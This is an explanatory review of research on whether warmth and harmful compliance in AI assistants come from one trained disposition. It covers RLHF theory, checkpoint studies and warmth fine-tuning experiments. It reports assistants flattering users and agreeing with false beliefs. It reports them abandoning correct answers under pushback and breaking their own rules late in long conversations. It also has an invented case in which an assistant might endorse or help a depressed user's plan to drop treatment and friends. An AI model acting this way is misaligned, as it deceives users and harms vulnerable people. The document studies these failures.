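# Warmth, rapport and harmful compliance in AI assistants: one trained disposition or several?

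## What the question means and what would answer it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use them for code and homework, and also for company, advice and comfort, so developers train them to be pleasant to talk to. This is usually harmless, but some people have come out of very long conversations with delusions or in a suicidal crisis, and according to Psychiatric Times (2025) several of them died.

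The question is whether one trained tendency makes an AI assistant both warm and willing to comply with harmful requests. If so, a company that makes its assistant warmer also makes it more dangerous. If the two have separate causes, developers can remove the harmful compliance and keep the warmth, though this may take work.

### How developers make an assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model is trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing. The result is a base model, which completes text and does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). It can write as a nurse, a flatterer or a bully. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who must work out the psychology of many characters to continue their speech.

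Developers then narrow this range. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model does the same prediction exercise on example instructions paired with good replies, which people or existing models have written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People rank several replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to score replies by itself. The assistant model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the goal as a score with a penalty for straying, which in simplified form is:

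reward(prompt, reply) − β × distance(model, starting model)

The number β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point during RLHF, so habits from pre-training and SFT can survive. The reward is only a proxy for a good reply, because it measures what raters preferred, and raters can prefer a reply that does the user no good. Commercial developers combine several reward scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

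### Warmth, rapport, sycophancy and harmful compliance

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intent, friendliness and care. This definition concerns how replies come across, not what happens inside the model. Rapport is the trust and closeness that build up over one or more conversations. An assistant can be warm in its first message, before there is any rapport.

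Sycophancy is harder to define. Anthropic uses the word for telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true and helpful. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces how the idea developed. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". Later researchers wanted something they could count. Perez and colleagues counted replies that repeated the user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues counted replies that matched the user's beliefs rather than the truth. Cheng and colleagues then added social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image by validating feelings, avoiding direct advice or accepting a premise that deserves a challenge. Much of the dispute is over whether something like the motive Cotra described lies behind all the behaviours that later researchers identified.

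The broad definitions carry a risk. If every reply that validates a feeling counts as sycophantic, then warm models are sycophantic by definition and there is nothing left to investigate. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a stricter rule with three conditions:

- The user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves.
- The reply moves towards it.
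- The move costs something in honesty, such as a correction left out or a premise left unexamined.

Warmth and empathy alone do not satisfy the rule. Three annotators applied it to 48 items, and their agreement on the final label was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. That is decent for a concept this hard to define, but two careful readers could still label the same reply differently.

Harmful compliance means going along with something that damages the user, either by endorsing it (harmful validation) or by helping with it (harmful assistance). It only partly overlaps with sycophancy. Praise for a bad poem is sycophantic but mostly harmless. However, OpenAI's description of its own sycophantic update included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which is close to harmful validation.

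### Three ways to go along

Ruth, an invented user, lives alone and attends a clinic for depression. For three months she has talked to an assistant most evenings. One night she writes that the treatment has done nothing and that her two oldest friends ring every Sunday only because they feel they must. She has decided to stop going to the clinic and answering her friends. She says it will then be just her and the assistant, and things will finally be quiet. Her message is an example of self-destructive framing because it presents isolation and the end of treatment as a relief.

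The assistant might reply that people who ring out of duty are not real friends. That reply would agree with a belief that is probably false, since two people who ring every Sunday seem to be her friends. The assistant might instead call her decision brave, which would endorse a damaging plan without necessarily stating anything false. Or it might help her carry out the plan by writing the message that ends the friendships and the note that cancels her next appointment.

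Any one of these can happen without the others. An assistant could accept Ruth's story about her friends and still urge her to keep the appointment. A curt assistant could write the cancellation note in two lines, without a kind word or an opinion. That would be harmful help without warmth, so warmth cannot be the whole explanation of harmful compliance.

Another reply is warm but does not go along with her. The assistant says it is glad she told it, and that the evenings sound very long. It says it sees her friends differently, because they have kept ringing, and that it would rather not write those messages. It asks what has made the treatment feel useless and suggests she tell her doctor about that before changing anything. It asks plainly whether she has thought about hurting herself, and gives her a crisis line in case she has. It also asks whether she could answer one of the friends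 this week, even briefly.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains sample replies of this type. In one, the model thanks a user who prefers talking to AIs over people, then explains that it is there to add to what people give, not replace them. Amanda Askell of Anthropic made the general point in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), where she described saying something hard to hear as a way of "exemplifying care for the person". So warmth doesn't by definition require harmful compliance, but it is still an open question whether the training that produces warmth also tends to produce harmful compliance.

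Researchers already score some of these failures separately, but they divide them differently. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tests models on simulated users with delusions, has one score for confirming a delusion and another, called harm enablement, for complying with requests that could lead to harm. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) also scores harm enablement, but it gives the top mark to replies that either encourage or facilitate harm, and the middle mark to replies that merely fail to address the danger. It counts self-neglect and prolonged isolation as harms, so calling Ruth brave could earn the same mark as writing her cancellation note. Two studies that both report "harm enablement" may therefore have measured different things.

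*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorts sycophancy by whether its target is factual claims, social situations, users' plans, their beliefs about themselves, or their supposed bond with the AI. Ruth's one message invites agreement about her friends, her plan and her bond with the assistant.

### One disposition or several

The single-disposition hypothesis is that one trained tendency produces both warmth and harmful compliance. Roughly, the model has learned to keep the user pleased with the conversation, and it does so through both kind phrasing and agreement. This would be plausible if, as Marks and colleagues propose, training a model on a reply makes its assistant character more like the sort of person who would give that reply. Rewarding thousands of tender, reassuring replies may then produce a character who is unwilling to disappoint anyone. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*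 (2026) tests a related hypothesis, that the more agreeable the persona a model plays, the more sycophantic it will be.

One rival account holds that warmth and harmful compliance are two traits with a shared source. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible sources. Kindness and softened truths often occur together in human writing, so a model that learns one pattern may also learn the other. Or the raters in RLHF may reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. This account differs only slightly from the single-disposition hypothesis, but the difference matters because one of two traits learned from the same source can change without the other. If warmth and compliance are related this way, better training examples could separate them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest examples of warm but honest disagreement of the kind skilled therapists practise.

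Another possibility is that the model stops playing the assistant, which is one of many characters it can produce. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that emotional conversations can pull a model away from that character, which researchers call persona drift. On this view, the trained assistant would have answered Ruth well, but after a long, intimate evening the model is no longer playing it. Warmth may contribute to the drift, but the harm comes from losing the trained behavior that would otherwise have prevented it.

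Or the model may miss the danger. Ruth's request to cancel an appointment would look ordinary without the rest of her evening. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how earlier signs of distress can change the meaning of a harmless-looking request. OpenAI has also admitted that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) treats recognising risk and responding well to it as separate tasks, and its scoring distinguishes inattention from uncritical affirmation. A model may write Ruth's cancellation note because it overlooks her distress, or because it affirms her plan despite recognising that distress.

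More than one of these accounts can be true, even of the same conversation, so the useful question is how much of the harmful compliance each explains.

### Five predictions

The single-disposition hypothesis makes five predictions. The table sets them beside what the rival accounts would lead one to expect.

| Test | Single disposition | Shared source | Lost character | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
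| Train for warmth alone | Harmful compliance rises | It rises, unless the examples include warm disagreement | Little change in short conversations | Little change when the user states the danger outright |
| Compare training stages | Warmth and compliance appear together | They may appear together | Compliance is present before assistant training and returns when that training slips | Compliance falls when training teaches recognition |
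| Look inside the model | One direction carries both | Two related directions, which researchers can move separately | Compliance follows distance from the assistant character | Compliance follows a weak internal signal of danger |
| Raise rapport, with length and content fixed | Compliance rises | It may rise, if close relationships in the training text are also accommodating | It rises only if closeness itself causes drift | No change |
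| Reduce one trait | The other falls | The other can stay | Restoring the character cuts compliance and keeps warmth | Better recognition cuts compliance and keeps warmth |

The most direct test is to train a model for warmth alone, which is difficult because the training examples must change the tone of its replies without changing their substance. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, count validating language as a sign of warmth, but a model that learns to validate users' feelings may also become more likely to validate their plans. If training that changed only tone also increased harmful compliance, the result would fit a single disposition and separate dispositions with a shared source equally well. Finding no increase would be more informative, because it would be strong evidence against a single disposition.

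Comparing training stages can also give stronger evidence against a single disposition than for one. Researchers can test a model after pre-training, after SFT and after RLHF. If warmth appears after SFT and harmful compliance only after RLHF, they are unlikely to be one tendency. Finding that both appear after RLHF would be weak evidence that they are one, because RLHF changes many things at once.

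Researchers can test the prediction about the inside of the model using its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. They can average the activations for warm replies and subtract the average for neutral ones to get a direction that represents warmth. They can find a direction for compliance in the same way and measure the angle between the two. They can also add the warmth direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, and see whether the model becomes more compliant. Steering gives better evidence, because a small angle may show only that the warm examples also happened to agree with the user.

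Rapport is difficult to isolate because it grows as conversations get longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that the company's safeguards become less reliable in long interactions. ChatGPT may point a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. Comparing long conversations with short ones therefore cannot separate the effect of rapport from that of length. A fair test would have Ruth disclose the same facts over the same number of messages, once to an affectionate assistant and once to a brisk one, and then make the same request. This control is still imperfect, because affection also changes the content of the conversation.

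The prediction that reducing one trait should reduce the other has the most at stake for developers, and OpenAI has publicly disputed it. In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), a company spokesperson argued that people often conflate warmth and sycophancy, but that the two come from different behaviours and developers can train and test them independently. A study of this prediction has to measure both traits before and after the change. It also has to check that the assistant remains useful, because a model that answers every sad message with only a hotline number will score low on both warmth and harmful compliance, whether or not the two are connected.

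## At which stage of training agreeableness appears

Two research groups tested models stage by stage in late 2026 and found much of the agreeableness in place before preference training began. Many researchers hold that RLHF makes assistants sycophantic, reasoning that raters like to hear that they are right, so training on their rankings rewards agreement. If RLHF were the only cause, that would support the single-disposition hypothesis, since raters presumably like kindness too, and one stage would be teaching both.

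### Where the belief comes from

The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down when the user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers had used human feedback to train all five, so the researchers examined that feedback as a possible cause.

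"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 labelled the pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of being picked, though not the best in every version of the analysis. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being picked by more than about 6%.

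The researchers then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the user. The model scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

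Training Claude 2 against this reward model gave less clear results. Two forms of sycophancy, biased feedback and repeating the user's mistakes, increased during reinforcement learning. But when the researchers instead had an earlier model write up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest score, two of the three forms they measured decreased. Sycophancy was also present when reinforcement learning started, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that pre-training and SFT had probably contributed. They claimed that human preferences drive sycophancy "in part", which is weaker than the belief that grew out of their work.

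*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a larger study of human rankings, gives the belief even less support. It covers three datasets and distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claims. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more validating reply 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In many cases, the raters favoured validation when the user was right.

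The exceptions matter more for someone like Ruth. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less validating one by 2.3 points. So raters can teach a model to endorse a user's bad judgement about other people, but whether they do depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge.

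### How rewarding one trait can raise another

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when training on a reward increases agreement. They start from the trade-off that RLHF makes between a high reward and staying close to the starting model. If training struck that balance perfectly, each reply's new probability would be:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

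The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, which grows very fast. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, which multiplies the reward.) In this ideal case, training makes high-scoring replies more common but adds none that the starting model couldn't already write.

Their main theorem follows from this formula. For any behaviour, including agreement with a false belief:

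change in the behaviour's rate = covariance(behaviour, exp(reward / β)) ÷ average of exp(reward / β)

The covariance, calculated here over the starting model's own replies, is positive when two things tend to occur together. So agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies have more of this exponential weight, on average, than the others. This can happen even if the reward is for something else, as long as it tends to occur with agreement.

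For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the theorem takes a simpler form. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree, and let W be the average of exp(reward / β) within a group of replies:

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (W of agreeing replies − W of other replies) ÷ W of all replies

If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, p is close to zero and training has little to amplify. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can also make agreement more common, even if agreeing replies score lower on average.

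Suppose, using invented numbers, that every user believes something false and that a starting model writes warm replies half the time and cool ones the other half. It agrees with the user in 40% of the warm replies and 20% of the cool ones, or 30% overall. The developer then rewards only warmth, giving each warm reply 0.5 and each cool reply 0, with β set to 0.25.

Each warm reply gets a weight of exp(0.5 / 0.25), which is about 7.4, while each cool reply keeps a weight of 1. Out of 100 replies, the 50 warm ones count for about 370 and the 50 cool ones for 50, so the warm share rises from 50% to 88%. Agreement rises to 0.88 × 40% plus 0.12 × 20%, or about 38%, although the developer never rewarded agreement.

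Warmth and agreement are separate traits in this model, though an outside observer who tested it before and after training would see them rise together and might well conclude that they were one. The model agreed in 40% of its warm replies both before and after training. Agreement rose only because warm replies became more common, so even a model that was always warm would agree no more than 40% of the time. If the starting model had agreed less often in its warm replies than in its cool ones, the same reward would have reduced agreement.

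Real training changes a network's weights, so it could also raise the rate of agreement within warm replies, which would be harder to explain by a change in the share of replies that are warm. An experimenter could distinguish these two effects by comparing agreement rates before and after training, both among equally warm replies and overall.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is:

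penalty = β × log(W of agreeing replies ÷ W of other replies)

or zero, if that comes out negative. They proved that this keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, while stopping agreement from rising above its starting level. In the illustration the penalty is about 0.085, and it does very little to warmth:

| Invented example | Warm replies | Replies that agree |
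|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% |
| After rewarding warmth | 88% | 38% |
| After rewarding warmth, with the penalty | 87% | 30% |

The correction only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any that the model had before RLHF remains. It also requires a detector to tell agreement from neutrality, which is hard when a reply endorses something by omission. Training may also produce replies that the detector misclassifies. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They point to Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy by using a similar penalty to choose among a model's replies.

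They tested whether reward models favour agreement in practice. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the best-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. RLHF can therefore push a model towards either agreement or correction, and on most of these questions it would push towards correction.

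The closest real counterpart to the illustration is an experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and an AI judge in place of human raters. For each of 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, the researchers trained one model to show the value and another to show its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for their opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, and it was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

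However, the training rewarded more than warmth. Another AI model had written the judge's instructions, and for supportiveness, the judge was to reward replies that "validate their views" and penalise replies that challenged the user. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they were likely to produce sycophancy. Among 20 values drawn at random, some increased it and others reduced it. Even the model trained against empathy agreed inappropriately at least as often as the neutral model. The experiment still shows that a developer who asks for kindness can end up rewarding agreement because the instructions confuse the two.

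### Testing a model after every stage

To find out when sycophancy appears, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved after each stage of training. Commercial developers rarely release these. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of small open models whose developers do release them. Instead of classic RLHF, these developers used direct preference optimization (DPO) or a closely related method, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

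Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every checkpoint. The pushback test measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a maths or medical question when a user argues for a wrong one. The opinion test measures how often it sides with a user's stated view on politics, philosophy or AI research, with 50% being neutral. The social test averages several measures of social sycophancy in replies to people who want personal advice. The scores below are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

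| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
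| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's opinion score, which rose 11.7 points during a separate final round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a computer can check.

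The 92% figure somewhat overstates the result, because the opinion test's neutral point is 50%. Measured from there, Tülu 3 had reached about 83% of its preference-trained level after SFT. The table is still hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these models.

The social scores that jump at SFT include two components that started at very different levels in the base models. One counts replies that validate the user's feelings, which is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues call warmth. The other counts replies that accept the user's framing of the situation, for example by taking Ruth's word that her friends ring only out of duty. On open-ended advice questions, the base models already accepted the user's framing in 80–86% of replies, compared with 63% for human advisers. They validated feelings in only 22–30%, and SFT raised that to 65–84%.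 Many base-model replies were garbled, but even among the coherent ones, only 37–47% validated feelings.

The models mostly accepted people's premises before they were trained as assistants, and learned to comfort people afterwards. Part of the jump in social sycophancy on the benchmark may just be the models becoming warmer. This fits poorly with the single-disposition hypothesis, in which one trained tendency produces both behaviors.

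In OLMo 3, preference training then moved validation of the user's feelings and acceptance of their framing in opposite directions. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in these cases the forum had decided that they had. Between SFT and preference training, the share of OLMo 3's replies that validated the poster's feelings rose from 74% to 88%, while the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88% to 71%. Both shares fell slightly in Tülu 3, and SmolLM3 became less validating with little change in framing. Still, the OLMo 3 result shows that the two don't have to move together.

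Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each training example activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the SFT stage used 7 to 43 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

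This evidence is weaker than the checkpoint scores. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of maths word problems about named people, such as a farmer weighing his cows to check a news report, and it is hard to see how these teach flattery. High-scoring data often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. In all three model families, the replies favoured in preference training also scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so preference training did push towards agreement, although the effect was small compared with that of SFT.

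Human preferences could also have entered through the SFT data. Other AI models, already trained on preferences, wrote much of it, and a small model that copies their replies may also copy the effects of that training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this, because the developers of those larger models have not published how they trained them. Their results therefore rule out the preference stage of these three models as the source of agreeableness, but not human preferences altogether.

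### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test separately how models respond to a claim in the prompt and to an objection to something they have already written. It covered 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Ruth's first message, with its account of her friends, is an example of the first situation. If the assistant questions that account and she replies that it doesn't understand, her reply is an example of the second.

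They also dealt with a problem in earlier studies, most of which counted how often a model changed its answer. That number depends on how strongly the user's suggestion affects the model, but also on how firmly the model held its answer in the first place. Yao and colleagues separated the two with three measures:

- The gap is the log of the probability of the model's own answer minus the log of the probability of the suggested answer.
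- The push is the gap before the suggestion minus the gap after it.
- A flip happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's most likely answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a model gives answer C a probability of 80% and answer B 10%. The gap in log probability is log(80/10), or about 2.1. The user writes "I think the answer is B", and the probabilities move to 50% and 40%. The gap is now 0.2, a shift of 1.9, but the model still answers C. A less certain model that starts at 50% and 30% has a gap of only 0.5, so the same shift would change its answer to B. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both by the same amount.

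This matters for comparing stages because assistant training greatly widens the gap between a model's first and second choices. It multiplied the typical gap by between two and twenty, while accuracy changed much less. Trained models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when a claim appeared in the prompt, even though the claims shifted their preferences at least as much.

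Base models already deferred to such claims, and the source of a claim affected them much as it affected the released models. For instance, a professor's statement had more effect than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten such pairs of statements across the lineages and four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same statement had more effect on both the base and the released model.

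Part of what looks like deference in a base model is only a response to seeing an answer's letter mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, yet it produced between half and all of the professor's effect. Assistant training strengthened actual deference in three lineages, OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, where the user's own opinion came to have far more effect than a bare mention. Training changed little in the Llama lineage.

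The result was different when the user responded to a correct answer by saying it didn't seem right and asking if the model was sure, without giving a reason or another answer. Base models mostly kept their answers, abandoning no more than 20% at any level of certainty, except for Qwen2.5 on its less certain questions. Every trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. The released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least certain, and between 6% and 52% on the fifth where they were most certain.

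The trained checkpoints switched to a different answer on 61–100% of questions when the user named it in the second message, but on only 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Firmness did little to prevent switching in most checkpoints. OLMo-2 switched on all of its firmest answers, but Qwen2.5's released model switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this switching compliance, because a model weighing evidence would change a doubtful answer more readily than a firm one.

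Giving way to an objection is therefore more likely than deference to reflect a trained tendency to please the user. It was already present after SFT, the stage at which Yang and colleagues saw emotional validation jump. That timing fits a single disposition, but it is weak evidence because SFT changes so much at once. Yao and colleagues did not measure warmth, so it is unknown whether the models that gave way most were also the warmest. Qwen2.5 shows that a developer can train an assistant that mostly keeps its firmest answers when a user disagrees.

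### Why the two studies disagree about base models

The two studies seem to contradict each other on how base models respond to pushback. Yang and colleagues found that base models did worst, dropping 59–78% of their correct answers, while Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept theirs.

Much of the difference comes from what the user wrote. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that always named a wrong answer, and many added a false claim of expertise, an invented explanation or a made-up citation. Half of the rebuttals came before the question, so they tested whether a model defers to a claim in the prompt. Both studies find that base models do. The other study used a bare objection, which gave the model no claim to defer to.

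The prompt format also made the base models more likely to change their answers. For rebuttals that followed an answer, Yang and colleagues ended the prompt with "Revised Answer:", which a base model continues. Text under that heading usually gives a new answer, so a model could change its answer because it was predicting the text well, without anything like a wish to please. Base models' answers are also less stable, so the same pressure will change more of them.

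Both groups tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which Tülu 3 is built on, so their results can be compared directly. Yao and colleagues found that it abandoned at most 20% of its answers at any level of firmness after a bare objection, but switched on about half of them when the user named an alternative. Yang and colleagues, whose rebuttals also named an alternative, found a similar figure of 59%.

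Both studies also found that Tülu 3 gives way most after SFT and less after preference training, while the OLMo models (version 2 in one study, version 3 in the other) give way more with each later stage. So preference training can reduce or increase this behaviour, depending on the recipe.

Yao and colleagues think their distinction also explains an older dispute. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, which is deference to a claim in the prompt. Later studies that found sycophancy growing with assistant training had often measured how models responded to pushback in conversation. This can't be the whole explanation, because in 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found hardly any sycophancy.

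### From small open models to commercial ones

The models in the stage-by-stage tests are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, roughly ten times the size of their main ones. Larger base models were scarcely more resistant, and a user's claim swayed the larger models about as much, though they gave the professor more weight relative to the user. These checks covered only claims in the prompt, so they don't show whether larger models give way less when a user objects. Even the main experiment stopped after the user's second message, whereas Ruth's conversations go on for months.

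DPO and RLHF also differ in the replies they train on. DPO usually learns from a fixed set, while in RLHF the model keeps writing new replies, so it has more opportunity to find ones that the reward model overrates. Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained with full RLHF was more sycophantic than its SFT version. Commercial developers may also reward a model for pleasing its actual users. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew as too sycophantic, suggests that late changes of this kind can have a large effect.

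A model can acquire most of its sycophancy before preference training, so a commercial developer who fixes only the reward may leave much of it in place. The measured size of each stage's effect is a poor guide to other models, however, since even Tülu and OLMo, two open projects with similar sequences of stages, moved in opposite directions. The tests also used exam questions, opinions and everyday disputes, so they don't show when a model begins to go along with self-destructive framing.

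The most direct evidence for a commercial model is still Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude 2, an assistant from 2023. Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began and became more so in some respects during it. Any company that keeps its checkpoints could run the same comparison on a current assistant and score warmth and harmful compliance separately at each stage.

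## Experiments that make models warmer

Training a finished assistant to be warmer tests the effect of warmth more directly than comparing training stages, which cannot isolate it. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with five models, and the warmer versions made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. A second group then trained models on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone and saw similar problems, so warmth may not have been the cause.

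### Rewriting conversations to be warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 of these, containing 3,667 replies, and balanced them across factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and everything else. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in the style of the user's closest and most supportive friend, with reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, but without changing the facts or meaning. The researchers checked a sample of 50 rewritten replies against the originals.

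They trained Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Much of the agreeableness in open models first appears at this stage of training. They measured warmth by comparing how probable a reply was after phrases such as "My friend said" with how probable it was after phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after its second pass. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

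The models then answered questions from four tests in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA has medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded to sound like a user asking about a relative. The fourth test has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. In their plain-language summary, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it is "fascinating how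 it can sometimes provide relief".

The researchers also added short personal remarks to the questions. In these, the user expressed sadness, anger or happiness, felt close to the model, admired it or treated it as a tool, or said that a lot or very little depended on the answer. Sadness had the largest effect, widening the gap in error rates between the warm and original models from 7.43 to 11.9 percentage points. In other versions, the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

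Sycophancy can explain only part of those 11 points. In the same analysis, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added only about 3.4 points. For instance, when asked for the deadliest war that the United States stayed out of, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, an answer with no obvious appeal to the user. A tendency to keep users happy may explain the additional 3.4 points, but it explains the other 7.6 poorly.

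### Where the "10 to 30 points" come from

According to the study's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, which seems inconsistent with an average of 7.43. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), breaks the results down by model and by what the user said. The table shows each warm model's drop in accuracy from its original, in points, averaged over the four tests.

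| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Close user | False belief | Sad, false belief | Close, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 27.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
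| Simple average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 | 11.1 |

The gap was at least 10 points in roughly a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition in the full breakdown. Nearly all of those involved Mistral Small or Qwen 32B, and the largest gap was 27.5 points. The abstract's range therefore describes the worst conditions rather than the typical effect. On plain questions, only Mistral Small had a gap above 10 points.

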